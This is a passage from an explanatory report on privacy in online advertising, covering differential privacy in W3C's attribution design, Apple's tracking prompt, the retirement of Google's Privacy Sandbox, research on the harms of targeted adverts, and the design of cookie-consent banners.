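Anna's shares, 37 and 64, add up to 101, which leaves 1 when divided by 100, but neither share on its own reveals anything about her. Each organisation adds up its column of shares and announces only the sum. The two sums add up to 102, which leaves 2, the correct number of sign-ups. The browser also attaches a proof that the numbers stay within an agreed limit, so a dishonest user cannot claim a thousand purchases.

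The reports stay secret as long as at least one of the two organisations is honest. If the two combine their data, they can read every report. The method protects accuracy less well, because a single dishonest organisation could falsify the totals.

### Differential privacy, and what the noise costs

An exact total can still reveal something about one person. If the meal-kit company gets a total of 1,000 sign-ups with Anna's report and 999 without it, it can tell from the difference that she signed up. The aggregation service therefore adds a random amount, called noise, to each total before releasing it. *Differential privacy* is a mathematical definition of how much protection such noise gives.

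Take two sets of data, D and D′, that are identical except that one includes Anna's data and the other does not. Let M be the procedure that computes the noisy result, and let S be any set of results it could publish. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every S:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

In words, no result may become more than e^ε times as likely because one person's data is included or left out. Here e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) measures the privacy loss. At ε = 0 the result would not depend on anyone's data, so it would be perfectly private but useless. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, so if someone thinks there is an even chance that Anna signed up, the published total can raise that estimate to 73% at most. W3C's draft uses a slightly weaker version, which lets the probability of a result exceed this limit by up to a small amount, δ (delta).

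A common way to meet the definition is to draw the noise from the *Laplace distribution*, which peaks sharply at zero and falls away equally on both sides. Its width should be the most that one person can change the total, divided by ε. If each person counts for at most one conversion and ε = 1, the width is 1 and the probability of a noise value x is proportional to e^(–|x|). Removing Anna moves the true count by 1, which changes the probability of any published number by a factor of at most e, as the definition requires.

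The typical size of this noise, its standard deviation, is √2 times the width, or about 1.4 conversions. It is the same whether the campaign sold to five people or five thousand.

| True number of conversions | Typical noise | Noise as a share of the count |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 0.14% |
| 100 | 1.4 | 1.4% |
| 20 | 1.4 | 7% |
| 5 | 1.4 | 28% |

A company with 520 sign-ups from one advert and 480 from another can safely pick the better one. If it divides its 1,000 sign-ups by town, age and time of day into 200 groups of five, most of the differences between groups could be noise. The method therefore makes small groups hard to measure accurately. Large advertisers will hardly notice this, but it could matter to the maker of left-handed guitars, who the industry says benefits from targeting and who might make only five sales in a month.

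The amount of noise in the total also depends on where it is added. W3C has the service add it once, to the total. If 10,000 browsers each added the same amount of noise to their own reports instead, the noise in the total would typically be about 141 conversions. But nobody would have to trust the service, because each report would already be noisy when it left the device.

A company could defeat the noise by requesting the same total a hundred times and averaging the answers. Browsers prevent this with a *privacy budget*. The privacy losses of separate releases add up, so two reports at ε = 0.5 use as much of the budget as one at ε = 1, and each of the two has twice the noise of the one. Under the W3C design, each advertiser's site has a limited budget for the impressions a browser saves in any one week. When the budget runs out, the browser leaves that week's impressions out of its reports,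 but the site still receives what looks like a normal report.

The formal guarantee protects one week of impressions in one browser from one advertiser's site, which is less than "one person" suggests. Anna has separate budgets on her phone and laptop, and each device gets a new one every week. W3C calls the choice of a week "largely arbitrary". Sites that know her email address could also combine what they learn, so browsers may set a second limit across all sites. W3C concedes that this shared limit has to be too high to give meaningful protection alone. The budget for each site gives stronger protection, but its proof relies on two assumptions that W3C says cannot hold in practice. One is that what an advertiser learns from its results never affects which adverts and purchases other sites later measure.

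Even with these gaps, the W3C design reveals far less than a pixel that reports every purchase. Topics gives much weaker protection by the same measure. Suppose its list contains 500 topics. If "Cycling" is among Anna's five for the week, Chrome returns it about 19% of the time. If not, Chrome returns it only as a random replacement, which happens 0.01% of the time. A single answer of "Cycling" is therefore about 1,900 times as likely if the interest is real, compared with the factor of 2.7 at ε = 1. The random answers add some doubt, but Topics protects people mainly because its categories are vague.

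Advertisers have practical objections too. A browser cannot connect an advert that Anna saw on television with a purchase on her laptop. It also cannot easily detect a fraudulent site that records adverts nobody saw, because the records stay on people's devices. The design can support experiments with a comparison group, but browsers have no standard way to keep a person in the same group across sites.

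Users must be able to turn the W3C system off. If they do, their browsers still send encrypted reports, but with only zeros in them, so sites cannot tell who has opted out and exclude them. This is better than what most cookie banners offer. However, W3C argues for including everyone by default, because larger groups make the results more useful without weakening anyone's protection. It accepts that some people will dislike this. European law may require the user's permission, as it may for contextual adverts.

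### Apple's permission prompt

Apple took a simpler approach with App Tracking Transparency, which took effect on iPhones and iPads in April 2021. Until then, an app could read the device's advertising identifier unless the owner had found and used the setting that blocked it. Under the new rule, an app that wants to track its users across other companies' apps and websites must first show an operating system prompt offering the choices "Ask App Not to Track" and "Allow". If the user refuses, the system gives the app a row of zeros instead of the identifier.

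This is privacy by default in Cavoukian's sense, because people who do nothing keep their identifier private. It needs no cryptography and no cooperation from advertisers, and it applies to every app on the device. Apple also gives advertisers limited reports on which adverts led people to install an app, without identifying those people.

The technical barrier covers only the identifier. When people refuse tracking, Apple's rules also forbid an app to track them through a hashed email address or the combined characteristics of their device. But the phone can't see what a company's servers do with an address the user typed in, so enforcement depends on Apple's review of apps. The prompt also doesn't apply when a company uses data from its own apps to target adverts within them, so it affects a small app that buys data from others more than a platform with a lot of its own data. Apple benefits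 from the same distinction when it sells adverts using its own data, and competition authorities have pursued the company over how it applied the rule. Even so, Meta says the change cost it substantial revenue.

### The rise and end of the Privacy Sandbox

Topics and Protected Audience belonged to the Privacy Sandbox, a collection of tools that Google announced in 2019. Google planned to make Chrome block *third-party cookies*, which belong to a company other than the site the user is visiting. The new tools would take over the cookies' advertising functions. Ten of the tools became generally available in 2023 and 2024. In mid-2024, however, Google decided to keep third-party cookies on by default and give users a choice about them. In April 2025 it dropped its plan for a new prompt offering that choice.

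On 17 October 2025, Google retired most of its Privacy Sandbox tools, including Topics, Protected Audience and its own tool for counting conversions. *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* (Chavez, 2025) attributes the decision to low adoption and industry feedback about the tools' expected value. Britain's competition authority released Google from its commitments about the project the same day, according to AdExchanger.

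Grib and colleagues have the best evidence on adoption. Every week from June 2025 to January 2026, they opened the 10,000 most popular websites in Chrome, accepted the cookie banners where they could, and recorded which Sandbox tools the pages used. Protected Audience fell from about 8% of sites in late June to almost none by early August, more than two months before Google's announcement, but Topics was still on about 17% of sites in January. Of the 265 organisations that had registered to use the restricted tools, only 50 used any Sandbox tool in the first week and 41 in the last.

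These figures support Google's claim of low adoption, but Google's decision about cookies helps explain them. Advertising companies had little reason to rewrite their software for tools that gave them less data while third-party cookies still worked. Two Google engineers made this connection when they proposed removing the tools from Chrome. Xiao (2025), in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, expected use of Topics to fall because companies could continue interest-based advertising with third-party cookies, and added that no other browser maker had shown interest in Topics. Jensen (2025), in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, cited the same decision when proposing to remove Protected Audience.

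The measurements began about a year after Google announced that the cookies would stay, so they cannot show how many companies would have switched if Google had blocked them. Earlier studies found Protected Audience on as many as a quarter of sites during intensive testing, which suggests that companies would prepare for a change they thought was coming. Grib and colleagues conclude that only regulation could cause a large shift. Apple's prompt is a partial counterexample, since Apple forced that change without a new law, though it did so by removing the old method.

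Adnostic's designers hoped that ad networks would offer a private service alongside a tracking service, because each would attract different customers. The Privacy Sandbox tested that arrangement on a much larger scale, and most companies kept using tracking cookies.

### What browsers offer in late 2026

Chrome still allows third-party cookies by default. Google has kept a few Sandbox tools that do not select adverts, such as one for signing in to websites and one for distinguishing people from bots. The only one in wide use is the *partitioned cookie*, which Grib and colleagues found on about half of all sites. A browser keeps a separate copy of this cookie for each site the user visits. An advertising company present on both a newspaper's site and a shop's therefore gets an unrelated number for Anna on each, and can't link her two visits from the cookies alone.

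Partitioned cookies are optional in Chrome, and most sites still had ordinary third-party cookies as well. Google's advertising domain doubleclick.com set partitioned cookies on about 12% of sites and ordinary ones on about 55%. Firefox partitions all third-party cookies by default, and Apple's Safari has blocked them by default since 2020. Anna's choice of browser therefore greatly affects how easily companies can follow her with cookies, though no browser can stop a shop from uploading her email address.

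The retired tools have been slow to disappear. Xiao reported that the share of page loads using Topics fell from 13% in November 2025 to 4.9% in June 2026, and proposed switching Topics off in stages from Chrome 150. Google's September 2026 release notes, *Chrome 153*, list Protected Audience under deprecations and removals.

Private conversion counting has the best prospects of any part of the programme. Chavez says Google will keep working on the shared W3C standard and use what companies learned from Google's own version. W3C's *WG New Spec*, the working group's request for technical review, notes that the developers of the Chrome, Firefox and Safari engines have all worked on early code for private attribution. But it does not yet list any pages for tracking work to add the new standard to a browser, and the September draft may still change.

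Some in the industry object to giving browsers this role at all. In Digiday's *W3C Attribution API prompts debate over the future of web measurement*, James Rosewell of the pressure group Movement for an Open Web argues that it could give browser makers too much influence over how advertisers measure results. The concern is fair because Google and Apple both make browsers and sell adverts. Aram Zucker-Scharff, an engineer at The Washington Post who co-chairs the working group, replies that its work is public and began before the Privacy Sandbox. Public meetings help outsiders check the design, but browser makers would still choose which aggregation services to trust.

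If browsers adopt the standard, it will solve only half of the original problem. Advertisers could count their sales privately, but ad networks could still use profiles to choose which adverts people see.

### Advertising agents without a privacy architecture

Advertisers are beginning to use AI agents, programs that plan campaigns, buy ad space and adjust spending with little supervision. Rowena Lam, a senior director at IAB Tech Lab, which writes the advertising industry's technical standards, complains that hardly anyone promoting these agents discusses privacy in a meaningful way. In *As AI Agents Transform Digital Advertising, Where's the Privacy Architecture?*, Lam (2026) asks who will check that a contract covers the data one agent passes to another, and how a consumer could have data deleted after several agents have handled it. An agent might also infer an illness, or find a harmless-looking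 category that stands in for one, without being told to.

Lam proposes building the limits into the software through which agents request data. An agent would have to specify the data and its purpose in a standard vocabulary, for example a person's purchase history for targeted advertising by a third party. The system would compare the request with the person's recorded consent, refuse it if they did not match, and log the result. Lam argues that agents could apply such rules more reliably than people, who forget and take shortcuts, and that the industry already has the vocabulary and consent signals it needs.

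This would have a computer enforce purpose limitation by checking every request, which is better than relying on a contract that nobody monitors. But the personal data would still circulate. Adnostic never gives the ad network Anna's history, whereas Lam's proposal gives it to an agent whenever the record shows that she agreed. The check cannot control what the agent later infers from that history. The logs could also become another detailed record of her unless engineers limit what they contain. The proposal would make consent easier to enforce, but its value to Anna depends on whether she understood what she was agreeing to.

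## Does targeting harm people?

Whether Anna should agree to tracking depends partly on what it could do to her. Researchers have studied five kinds of harm. *Inference* means someone works out facts she never disclosed. *Singling out* means an advertiser can pick her out from millions of users. *Exclusion* means the system keeps adverts for jobs or homes from her because of her sex, race or age. *Exploitation* means an advertiser preys on a weakness, such as debt, illness or gullibility. *Onward flow* means data collected for advertising reach buyers who want them for something else.

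All five are hard to measure, because people rarely see what happens to their data. LaMontagne reports in *The FTC, Consumer Data Collection, and the Future of Online Advertising* that the FTC's chairman asked at a February 2026 workshop how the agency could recognise a privacy harm that most consumers do not understand. Much of the best evidence therefore comes from researchers who bought test adverts, collected the adverts people saw, or compared places before and after a change in the rules.

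### Inference: what likes and adverts reveal

The classic study, *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013), analysed the Facebook "likes" of about 58,000 American volunteers. Given the likes of one gay man and one straight man, the model correctly identified which was gay 88% of the time. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay group, so the model relied mostly on likes that seem unrelated to sexual orientation.

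When a trait is rare, even a good model can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 users have a certain illness. A model flags 90 of them, but it also flags one in ten of the others, or 990 people. Only 90 of the 1,080 flagged users, about 8%, are ill. The model is still useful to an advertiser, because that is about eight times the share among all users. But the 990 users flagged wrongly see adverts related to an illness they do not have, and a relative or colleague who notices the adverts may conclude that they are ill.

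Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, used an off-the-shelf language model to infer personal details from adverts, without the large set of labelled data that Kosinski's team needed to train its model. The 891 Australian volunteers had installed a browser extension that recorded 435,314 Facebook adverts they saw between 2021 and 2023, and had answered a questionnaire about themselves. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash first wrote a short description of each advert. It then used the descriptions from each visit to Facebook to make a guess about the person and summarise the clues. Finally, it combined the summaries from all of that person's visits.

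| Trait | Model correct | Better of two guesses from national statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 76% | 50% |
| Age (seven brackets) | 41% | 21% |
| Education | 44% | 27% |
| Employment | 62% | 57% |
| Party preference | 42% | 20% |
| Income (twelve brackets) | 9% | 9% |

The abstract describes these reconstructions as accurate, which overstates the results. The model got most people's party wrong and could infer almost nothing about exact income. On employment, it did only five points better than guessing "employed full-time" for everyone. Its guesses about age were usually close, with an average error of less than one bracket when correct guesses are included. The party result also makes the model look better than it was, because the volunteers were politically unusual. Only 3% of them matched the most common choice in the national figures. On a score that gives every party equal weight,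 the model reached 26%, compared with 16% for random guesses based on national figures.

However, newer models would probably do better. In a test on 100 single visits, GPT-5 identified gender 76% of the time, compared with 60% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 74% for six human judges. Human judging cost 223 times as much as the automated method.

Chen and colleagues consider an attacker who runs a coupon finder or similar browser extension with permission to read web pages. Such an extension could also read the rest of each page, which would often reveal more than the adverts. The researchers reply that one that collected browsing histories would be more likely to alarm the people who review extensions. They have shown that adverts leak information about their viewers, but have no evidence that anyone is exploiting this. Meta removed health causes, religion, political beliefs and sexual orientation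 from its targeting options in 2022. Chen and colleagues argue that this offers limited protection because the delivery system still sends different people different adverts.

### Singling out one person among millions

In 2010, Aleksandra Korolova showed in *Privacy Violations Using Microtargeted Ads* that Facebook's advertising tools could reveal facts that users had hidden. Suppose an attacker knows the age, town, employer and university of a user called Anna, and that no other user matches all four. The attacker aims two campaigns at that combination, identical except that one adds the condition "interested in men" and the other "interested in women". Facebook then reports impressions for only one of them, which reveals the preference Anna had hidden on her profile. Facebook responded by requiring an audience of about 20 people, but Korolova pointed out that an attacker could reach that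 number with fake accounts.

In *Unique on Facebook* (2021), González-Cabañas, Cuevas and colleagues studied the interests that Facebook had assigned to 2,390 users. They estimated that a person's four rarest interests alone would identify them with 90% probability, as would 22 of their interests picked at random. They then tried to reach three members of their own team with adverts that nobody else would see. Most campaigns that used 18 or more interests reached only the intended person.

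Both results are now partly out of date. Advertisers can no longer target the sensitive interests, and Meta's automated products treat many of the others as suggestions, so an attacker can't rely on an advert staying within a narrow group. OpenAI requires at least 25,000 matched users, far more than Facebook's minimum of 20. Campaign statistics can still reveal facts about a larger group, as Hogan and colleagues show. But the cheap, direct attack on one person worked because advertisers could combine narrow criteria without limit, and platforms can prevent that while keeping targeted advertising.

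### Exclusion: the job adverts people never see

The early cases concerned advertisers' own choices. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* recounts how journalists discovered in 2016 that Facebook sorted users by "ethnic affinity" and let advertisers exclude some of the groups. Facebook withdrew the categories for housing, credit and job adverts three months later. In September 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union accused Facebook of letting employers advertise roofing and driving jobs only to men. The organisation's lawyer said it had struggled to find plaintiffs because Facebook users don't know what they aren't seeing.

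Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through Optimization*, tested whether Facebook's system would exclude people even when the advertiser hadn't asked it to. They bought adverts for different jobs, targeting each at the same audience with the same budget, and looked at who saw them. Facebook reports viewers' gender but not their race, so the team used voter records to build audiences in which a viewer's region indicated their race. In the most extreme cases, the people who saw adverts for lumber jobs were 90% male and 72% white, those who saw adverts for supermarket cashiers were 85% female, and those who saw adverts for taxi jobs were 75% Black.

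Facebook's system predicted from the image who would respond to an advert and acted on that prediction, so the skew did not depend on men clicking on the lumber adverts. The team showed this by making some images almost completely transparent, so that people saw a blank space but software could still read the picture. The skew remained. The system ranks adverts by expected value, so an advert with a higher predicted click rate among men wins more auctions for men. Prices can add to the effect. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) found that an advert for science careers reached fewer women than men because other advertisers were paying more to reach young women.

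Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) tested whether advertising systems merely match people to jobs they are qualified for. They compared adverts for delivery drivers at Domino's, whose drivers are mostly men, and at Instacart, whose drivers are mostly women. The jobs need similar qualifications, but Facebook's delivery still reproduced the gender difference. The researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn, which suggests that a large advertising system can avoid it.

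In June 2022, Meta settled a housing discrimination case with the US Department of Justice. It agreed to build a system that compares the people who have seen a housing advert with those who were eligible to see it, and adjusts the bidding to narrow differences by sex and estimated race. Meta later extended the system to job and credit adverts. Imana, Shen and colleagues evaluated it in 2025 and found that it reduced the differences but raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. The settlement permits this because compliance depends on whether groups are treated alike and does not require that more people see the adverts. The researchers also tested an alternative that reduced the differences at a lower cost.

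The settlement does not cover other adverts or other countries. In 2024, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann found that Meta showed adverts for certain for-profit colleges to a larger share of Black users than it did comparable adverts for public universities. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights concluded in a non-binding opinion that Facebook's delivery of job adverts discriminated by sex.

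Discrimination in ad delivery is the harm with the firmest experimental evidence, because researchers could hold everything constant except the advert. The experiments cannot measure how many people missed a job or a home as a result. The remedy also has a privacy drawback, because Meta has to estimate people's race to check that its system does not disadvantage them.

### Exploitation: distress, gambling and scams

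Advertisers can buy audiences whose names suggest vulnerability. Hogan and colleagues list "strugglers and strivers – credit reliant" and "receptive to emotional messaging" among them. In 2017, The Australian reported that Facebook had told an advertiser it could detect when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. Facebook replied that it did not offer tools to target people by their emotional state. Such labels and sales pitches show that someone expected demand for this kind of targeting, but they are weak evidence of how often advertisers used it or how it affected the people they reached.

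Chen and colleagues found that gambling adverts in their Australian data went disproportionately to socially and economically vulnerable groups, though their volunteers do not represent the whole population. The data cannot show whether advertisers chose to target those groups or the delivery system selected them, but the distinction would make little difference to someone with a gambling problem.

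In November 2025, Reuters reported that, according to internal Meta documents, people who clicked on scam adverts were likely to see more of them because the system personalises adverts by past behaviour. This is expected of a model that learns from clicks, because a click on a fake investment offer counts as a success like any other. The documents also included an estimate that about a tenth of Meta's 2024 revenue came from adverts for scams and banned goods. Meta called that figure rough and too inclusive, and said the documents gave a selective picture of its work against fraud.

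On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced its preliminary view that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act in its handling of scam adverts (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission refers to millions of deceptive adverts that were shown billions of times in the EU. In its preliminary view, Meta failed to properly assess the risk, for example from AI-generated images of public figures who seem to endorse an investment. It also faults Meta's measures against fake accounts that post scam adverts in bulk, and its tools for reporting them. Meta can now inspect the file and reply. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

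The finding concerns how Meta checks advertisers and manages risk. It does not establish whether profiles made the scams more effective, and the suggested remedies, such as verifying who is behind an advert, would be just as useful on a platform without profiles. Campaigners who cite it as a ruling against targeting would be overstating it. The reported effect of clicking is more relevant to the case against targeting, but it comes from a news report on company documents, and nobody outside Meta has measured its size.

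The best numerical evidence on fraud is about data collection. In *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud* (2023, revised August 2025), Bian, Pagel and colleagues used Apple's tracking permission prompt as a natural experiment. The prompt affected iPhones but not Android phones, so they compared American postcode areas with many and few iPhone users, before and after the prompt was introduced in April 2021. They counted complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator. For each additional 10 percentage points of iPhone users in an area, complaints fell by 6.1% relative to other areas. Since 83% of iPhone users had refused tracking, the researchers convert this to a 7.3% fall for each additional 10 percentage points of people who refused (6.1 ÷ 0.83).

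Areas with many iPhones tend to be richer, so the comparison works only if complaints would otherwise have followed the same trend everywhere. Bian and colleagues found no difference in trends before the prompt appeared. The fall was mostly in complaints about crimes that depend on stolen data, such as identity theft and account takeovers, while complaints about mortgages or student loans changed little. They also found that financial fraud rose in areas whose internet providers had poor data protection practices after the United States repealed privacy rules for providers in 2017, before the rules had taken effect.

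The effect was smaller in a broader FTC database that covers all kinds of fraud. Bian and colleagues estimate that the prompt saved consumers about $274 million a year, roughly 2% of the $12.5 billion that Americans reported losing to fraud in 2024. The study supports limits on collecting and sharing data. It cannot isolate the effect of targeted adverts, because criminals can use a victim's details to take over a bank account without showing an advert.

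### Onward flow: where advertising data end up

Bian and colleagues tried to trace how the data reach criminals. After Apple's change, companies with popular financial apps had fewer security incidents. Prices for data from mobile phones also rose in illegal online markets, which is consistent with a smaller supply. The researchers concede that this part of the evidence is not definitive, because the markets are hidden.

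The legal trade is better documented. In December 2024, the FTC accused the data broker Mobilewalla of collecting people's data from real-time bidding auctions and keeping the data even when it had not won the auction. According to the complaint, the company gathered more than 500 million advertising identifiers with precise locations between January 2018 and June 2020. It used such data to study who had attended protests and to group people by visits to places such as pregnancy centres. An exchange cannot monitor this kind of misuse once it has sent out a bid request. Mobilewalla settled and agreed to stop taking data from the auctions for any purpose other than bidding.

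In 2024, the German news site netzpolitik.org and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk obtained a free sample from another broker. It contained 3.6 billion location records from phones in Germany, and the journalists could follow individuals, including staff of security agencies, from home to work. In January 2025, hackers stole location data from the broker Gravy Analytics. The website 404 Media reported that much of it seemed to have come through the advertising auctions, without the app developers' knowledge. Some requests are sensitive even without a location. For example, bidders can infer a user's likely sexual orientation from a request sent by the gay dating app Grindr.

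This harm can occur without targeting, because the same records would be just as dangerous in the wrong hands if a company collected them and never used them to choose adverts. Yet much of the data exists only because advertisers will pay for it, which is why campaigners treat collection and targeting as a single problem.

### Do buyers get a worse deal?

The industry can fairly object that a list of harms leaves out the benefits. In the economic model in *Flexible Demand Manipulation* (2024), targeted adverts can leave buyers better or worse off. A ban can reduce the losses in this model, but it cannot leave buyers better off than with no advertising, whereas more finely tuned rules could.

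The largest experiment found no measurable harm from seeing adverts. Since 2013, Facebook has kept adverts out of the main feed of a randomly chosen 0.5% of its users. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues surveyed 53,083 people in 13 countries for *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2025), some from this group and some who saw adverts as usual. They offered each person between $5 and $100 to leave Facebook for a month, and told them that some of those who accepted would get the money. They estimated that half of the users without adverts would accept $31.95 for the month, and half of those with adverts would accept $31.04. The difference was not statistically significant, and the sample was large enough that a true gap of more than $3.18 would probably have shown up.

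If people found the adverts very unpleasant, they should have valued the advert-free version more. Either the adverts bother people little, or some benefit, such as discovering products, makes up for the annoyance. Random assignment is a strong design, but the findings call for care because four of the seven researchers work at Meta and a fifth did during the study. A more basic limit is that the experiment compared adverts with no adverts, rather than targeted adverts with untargeted ones. People also cannot put a price on an inference or a data sale that they never hear about.

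In *Behavioral advertising and consumer welfare* (2022), Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti asked whether products in behavioural adverts are good deals. In their first experiment, 487 Americans visited websites known to show such adverts, and each submitted links to three adverts. Assistants then used a search engine to find a competing product for each advertised one. About a week later, the participants rated the products from their own adverts, the competing products, and a random selection from other participants' adverts, all in random order. The team also recorded prices and sellers' ratings, and repeated the experiment a year later with about 490 people.

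Jiang reports in *Discussion "Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare"* that products in the adverts cost on average 8.5% more than comparable products in the search results in the first experiment, and 25% more in the second. Sellers with an F, the lowest grade from the Better Business Bureau, appeared more often in the adverts than in the search results. Customer reviews differed less, with sellers in the first experiment averaging 3.41 stars out of five in the adverts and 3.53 in the search results.

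The comparison with search cannot establish that targeting gives people bad deals, though these results are often read that way. A seller with high prices would charge the same in a contextual advert. The comparison with random products is a better test of targeting, because those products came from adverts meant for someone else. Participants found the products in their own adverts more relevant and were more willing to buy them, so targeting did help. But in the second experiment, Schnadower Mustri and colleagues found that the higher relevance was due to products people had already searched for. This makes the benefit smaller, because an advert for shoes that Anna looked at last week saves her little effort.

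Schnadower Mustri and colleagues also estimated that buyers would gain least overall from random products and, once sellers' quality was taken into account, slightly more from search results than from targeted adverts. These estimates rest on what people said they would buy. Of the 487 people in the first experiment, 385 used an ad blocker, an opt-out or a similar tool, which may have weakened the targeting. The researchers also warn that results from display adverts in Chrome on computers may not apply to phones or social media, where much of today's targeting takes place.

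Small sellers did gain from targeting. In the first experiment, the 20 most common websites accounted for 50% of the search results but only 35% of the adverts, which supports the industry's argument that targeting helps unknown firms find customers. Buyers may benefit too if this keeps markets competitive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite Deisenroth and others (2024), who found that less effective digital advertising led to more concentrated markets and higher prices in the United States. At the FTC's workshop, the economist Nils Wernerfelt presented data showing that Apple's restrictions had raised the cost of winning a customer by 37% for the median advertiser. LaMontagne notes that the advertisers studied depended heavily on Facebook, so other small firms may have lost less.

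Moradi, Cheyre and Acquisti (2026) review the wider literature in *Economic Rationales for Regulating Behavioral Ads* and call the evidence on consumers mixed. One experiment they describe found that people who installed an ad blocker regretted fewer of their purchases, while people who removed one became less satisfied with what they had bought. This is evidence against online adverts in general, because ad blockers remove contextual adverts as well as targeted ones. Acquisti is an author of both this review and the shopping experiments, so the two are not independent. On present evidence, the average buyer neither gains nor loses much from targeted adverts. A few people could still lose a lot, and the evidence on fraud and gambling suggests that those are the areas to check for such losses.

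### What contextual advertising would change

Replacing targeted adverts with contextual ones would reduce these harms very unevenly.

| Harm | Main source | If all adverts were contextual |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | Collection, although targeted adverts also leak traits | Far fewer profiles, but an advert still reflects what the person is reading |
| Singling out | Targeting by narrow combinations of traits | Almost disappears, since a page has many readers |
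| Exclusion | Targeting, including automated delivery | Continues where men and women, or different ethnic groups, read different pages |
| Exploitation | Dishonest advertisers and weak checks, with targeting as an aid | Continues, but scams can no longer follow people who once clicked |
| Onward flow | Collection and sharing | Ends only if bid requests also stop carrying identifiers and locations |

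A publisher can sell a contextual advert through the same auction as a targeted one, with the same data in the bid request. Ending the trade in location data therefore requires changing what the auctions send out, as well as how advertisers choose their audiences.

Contextual adverts can also reach vulnerable people with some precision. Zard, Goga and colleagues call this "contextual micro-targeting" in *Feedback to the European Data Protection Board's Guidelines 3/2025*. A company selling a dubious health supplement can place its adverts beside YouTube videos called "Coping with depression", and a political campaign can pick channels with mainly Christian, Muslim or Jewish audiences. Generative AI makes it easier to compile lists of such videos in bulk. The advertiser never processes anyone's personal data, so the GDPR's rules on sensitive data and the Digital Services Act's ban on sensitive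 profiling may not apply. Advertisers can reach children in the same way, through videos made for them.

Viewers may not find out why they were shown an advert. Zard and colleagues created test users on YouTube who had opted out of personalised adverts. YouTube's explanations listed only age and general location, although the users' search terms had affected which adverts they saw.

For the person watching, an advert based on the video's content still differs from one based on a profile. The supplement advert reaches her while she is watching a video about depression, and this requires no record of her illness. With a profile, the advert could also reach her on a recipe site a month later, or on the living-room television. Zard and colleagues would have the law treat any attempt to estimate a user's traits as profiling, even if it relies only on the content of the page. Taken literally, this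 would cover a running-shoe advert beside an article about marathons, since the advertiser is guessing that the reader runs. A rule confined to sensitive subjects would cover the supplement advert but not the running-shoe advert.

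## Can people give real consent to it?

European law and the industry's own schemes leave much of the decision about tracking to the person being tracked. This works only if a click on "accept" expresses a decision. The company's records look the same whether a user clicks because they have thought about who will receive their data or because a banner covers the recipe they came for.

### The legal test

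The GDPR sets conditions for valid consent in Articles 4 and 7, and each is hard for an advertising system to meet.

| Consent must be | What this requires | Where advertising systems struggle |
|---|---|---|
| Freely given | Anna can refuse without suffering for it | Refusing may cost money or bring a worse service |
| Specific | She can agree to one purpose and refuse another | One button often covers many purposes and hundreds of companies |
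| Informed | She knows who wants the data, and why | The chain of recipients is long, and models draw conclusions that nobody listed |
| Unambiguous | She does something that clearly means yes | People click to clear the screen |
| As easy to withdraw as to give | Changing her mind takes no more effort than agreeing | "Accept" is on the first screen and the way back is in a menu |

The company has to prove that it met these conditions. In 2019, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a box ticked in advance is not consent. In a 2020 case about Orange Romania, a phone company whose sales staff had ticked the box for customers, it held that people must be able to determine easily what will follow from agreeing. BEUC's *Users still stuck in the mud* (2026), an analysis by the umbrella group of European consumer organisations, concludes from this case that a company must not only list the formal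 items in the GDPR but also make sure users genuinely understand what it does with their data.

### How the banner changes the answer

In *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Christine Utz and colleagues tested cookie banners on more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. People were most likely to interact with a banner in the lower left of the screen. More of them accepted tracking when the choice was a simple yes or no than when they had to allow each category or company separately. Highlighted buttons and pre-ticked boxes also strongly affected people's choices. The researchers estimated that if websites left every box unticked, as the GDPR's rule on default settings suggests they should, fewer than 0.1% of visitors would agree to third-party cookies.

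For *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Midas Nouwens and colleagues examined the consent banners on 680 popular British websites. Only 11.8% met three minimum conditions: no boxes were pre-ticked, refusing was as easy as accepting, and users consented by a clear action. The team also showed eight banner designs to 40 volunteers as they browsed. Moving the "reject" button off the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, and putting detailed choices on the first screen lowered it by 8 to 20 points. Whether the notice blocked the page made no difference.

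Forty people is a small sample, but larger experiments have since confirmed that banner design affects people's choices. Nataliia Bielova and colleagues (2024) tested six banners on 3,947 people in France for the French data protection authority. Highlighting the "decline" button substantially changed people's decisions. The effect also lasted briefly, so people who had seen a slanted banner responded differently to a neutral one soon afterwards. A company can therefore benefit from another company's manipulative design.

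Chiara Farronato, Andrey Fradkin and Tesary Lin (2025) varied the cookie banners people saw during ordinary browsing. Hiding an option behind extra clicks strongly affected people's choices, while changing colours or emphasis had a weaker effect. When the design did not push people either way, they accepted all cookies more than half the time. This is evidence that an honest banner would not end most tracking, contrary to what campaigners sometimes assume.

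Regulators have acted against the clearest manipulation. The law firm Lewis Silkin's article *When the cookie crumbles* (2025) reports that the French data protection authority, the CNIL, found that people creating Google accounts could not consent freely because refusing advertising cookies was harder than accepting them. Equally easy options would solve that problem, but they would not make people read the text, and there may be no perfectly neutral way to word it. Apple's prompt, for example, makes both answers equally easy but asks about "tracking", a word few advertisers would choose.

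### Consent or pay

Many European news sites, and later Meta, replaced the "reject" button with *consent or pay*, where a visitor either accepts tracking or pays a fee. According to the campaign group noyb, more than 99% of visitors given this choice accept tracking.

| What people saw | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Separate boxes, none ticked in advance (Utz and colleagues) | Below 0.1% |
| Apple's tracking prompt (Bian and colleagues) | 17% |
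| Cookie banners that did not push either way (Farronato and colleagues) | More than half |
| Consent or pay (noyb) | More than 99% |

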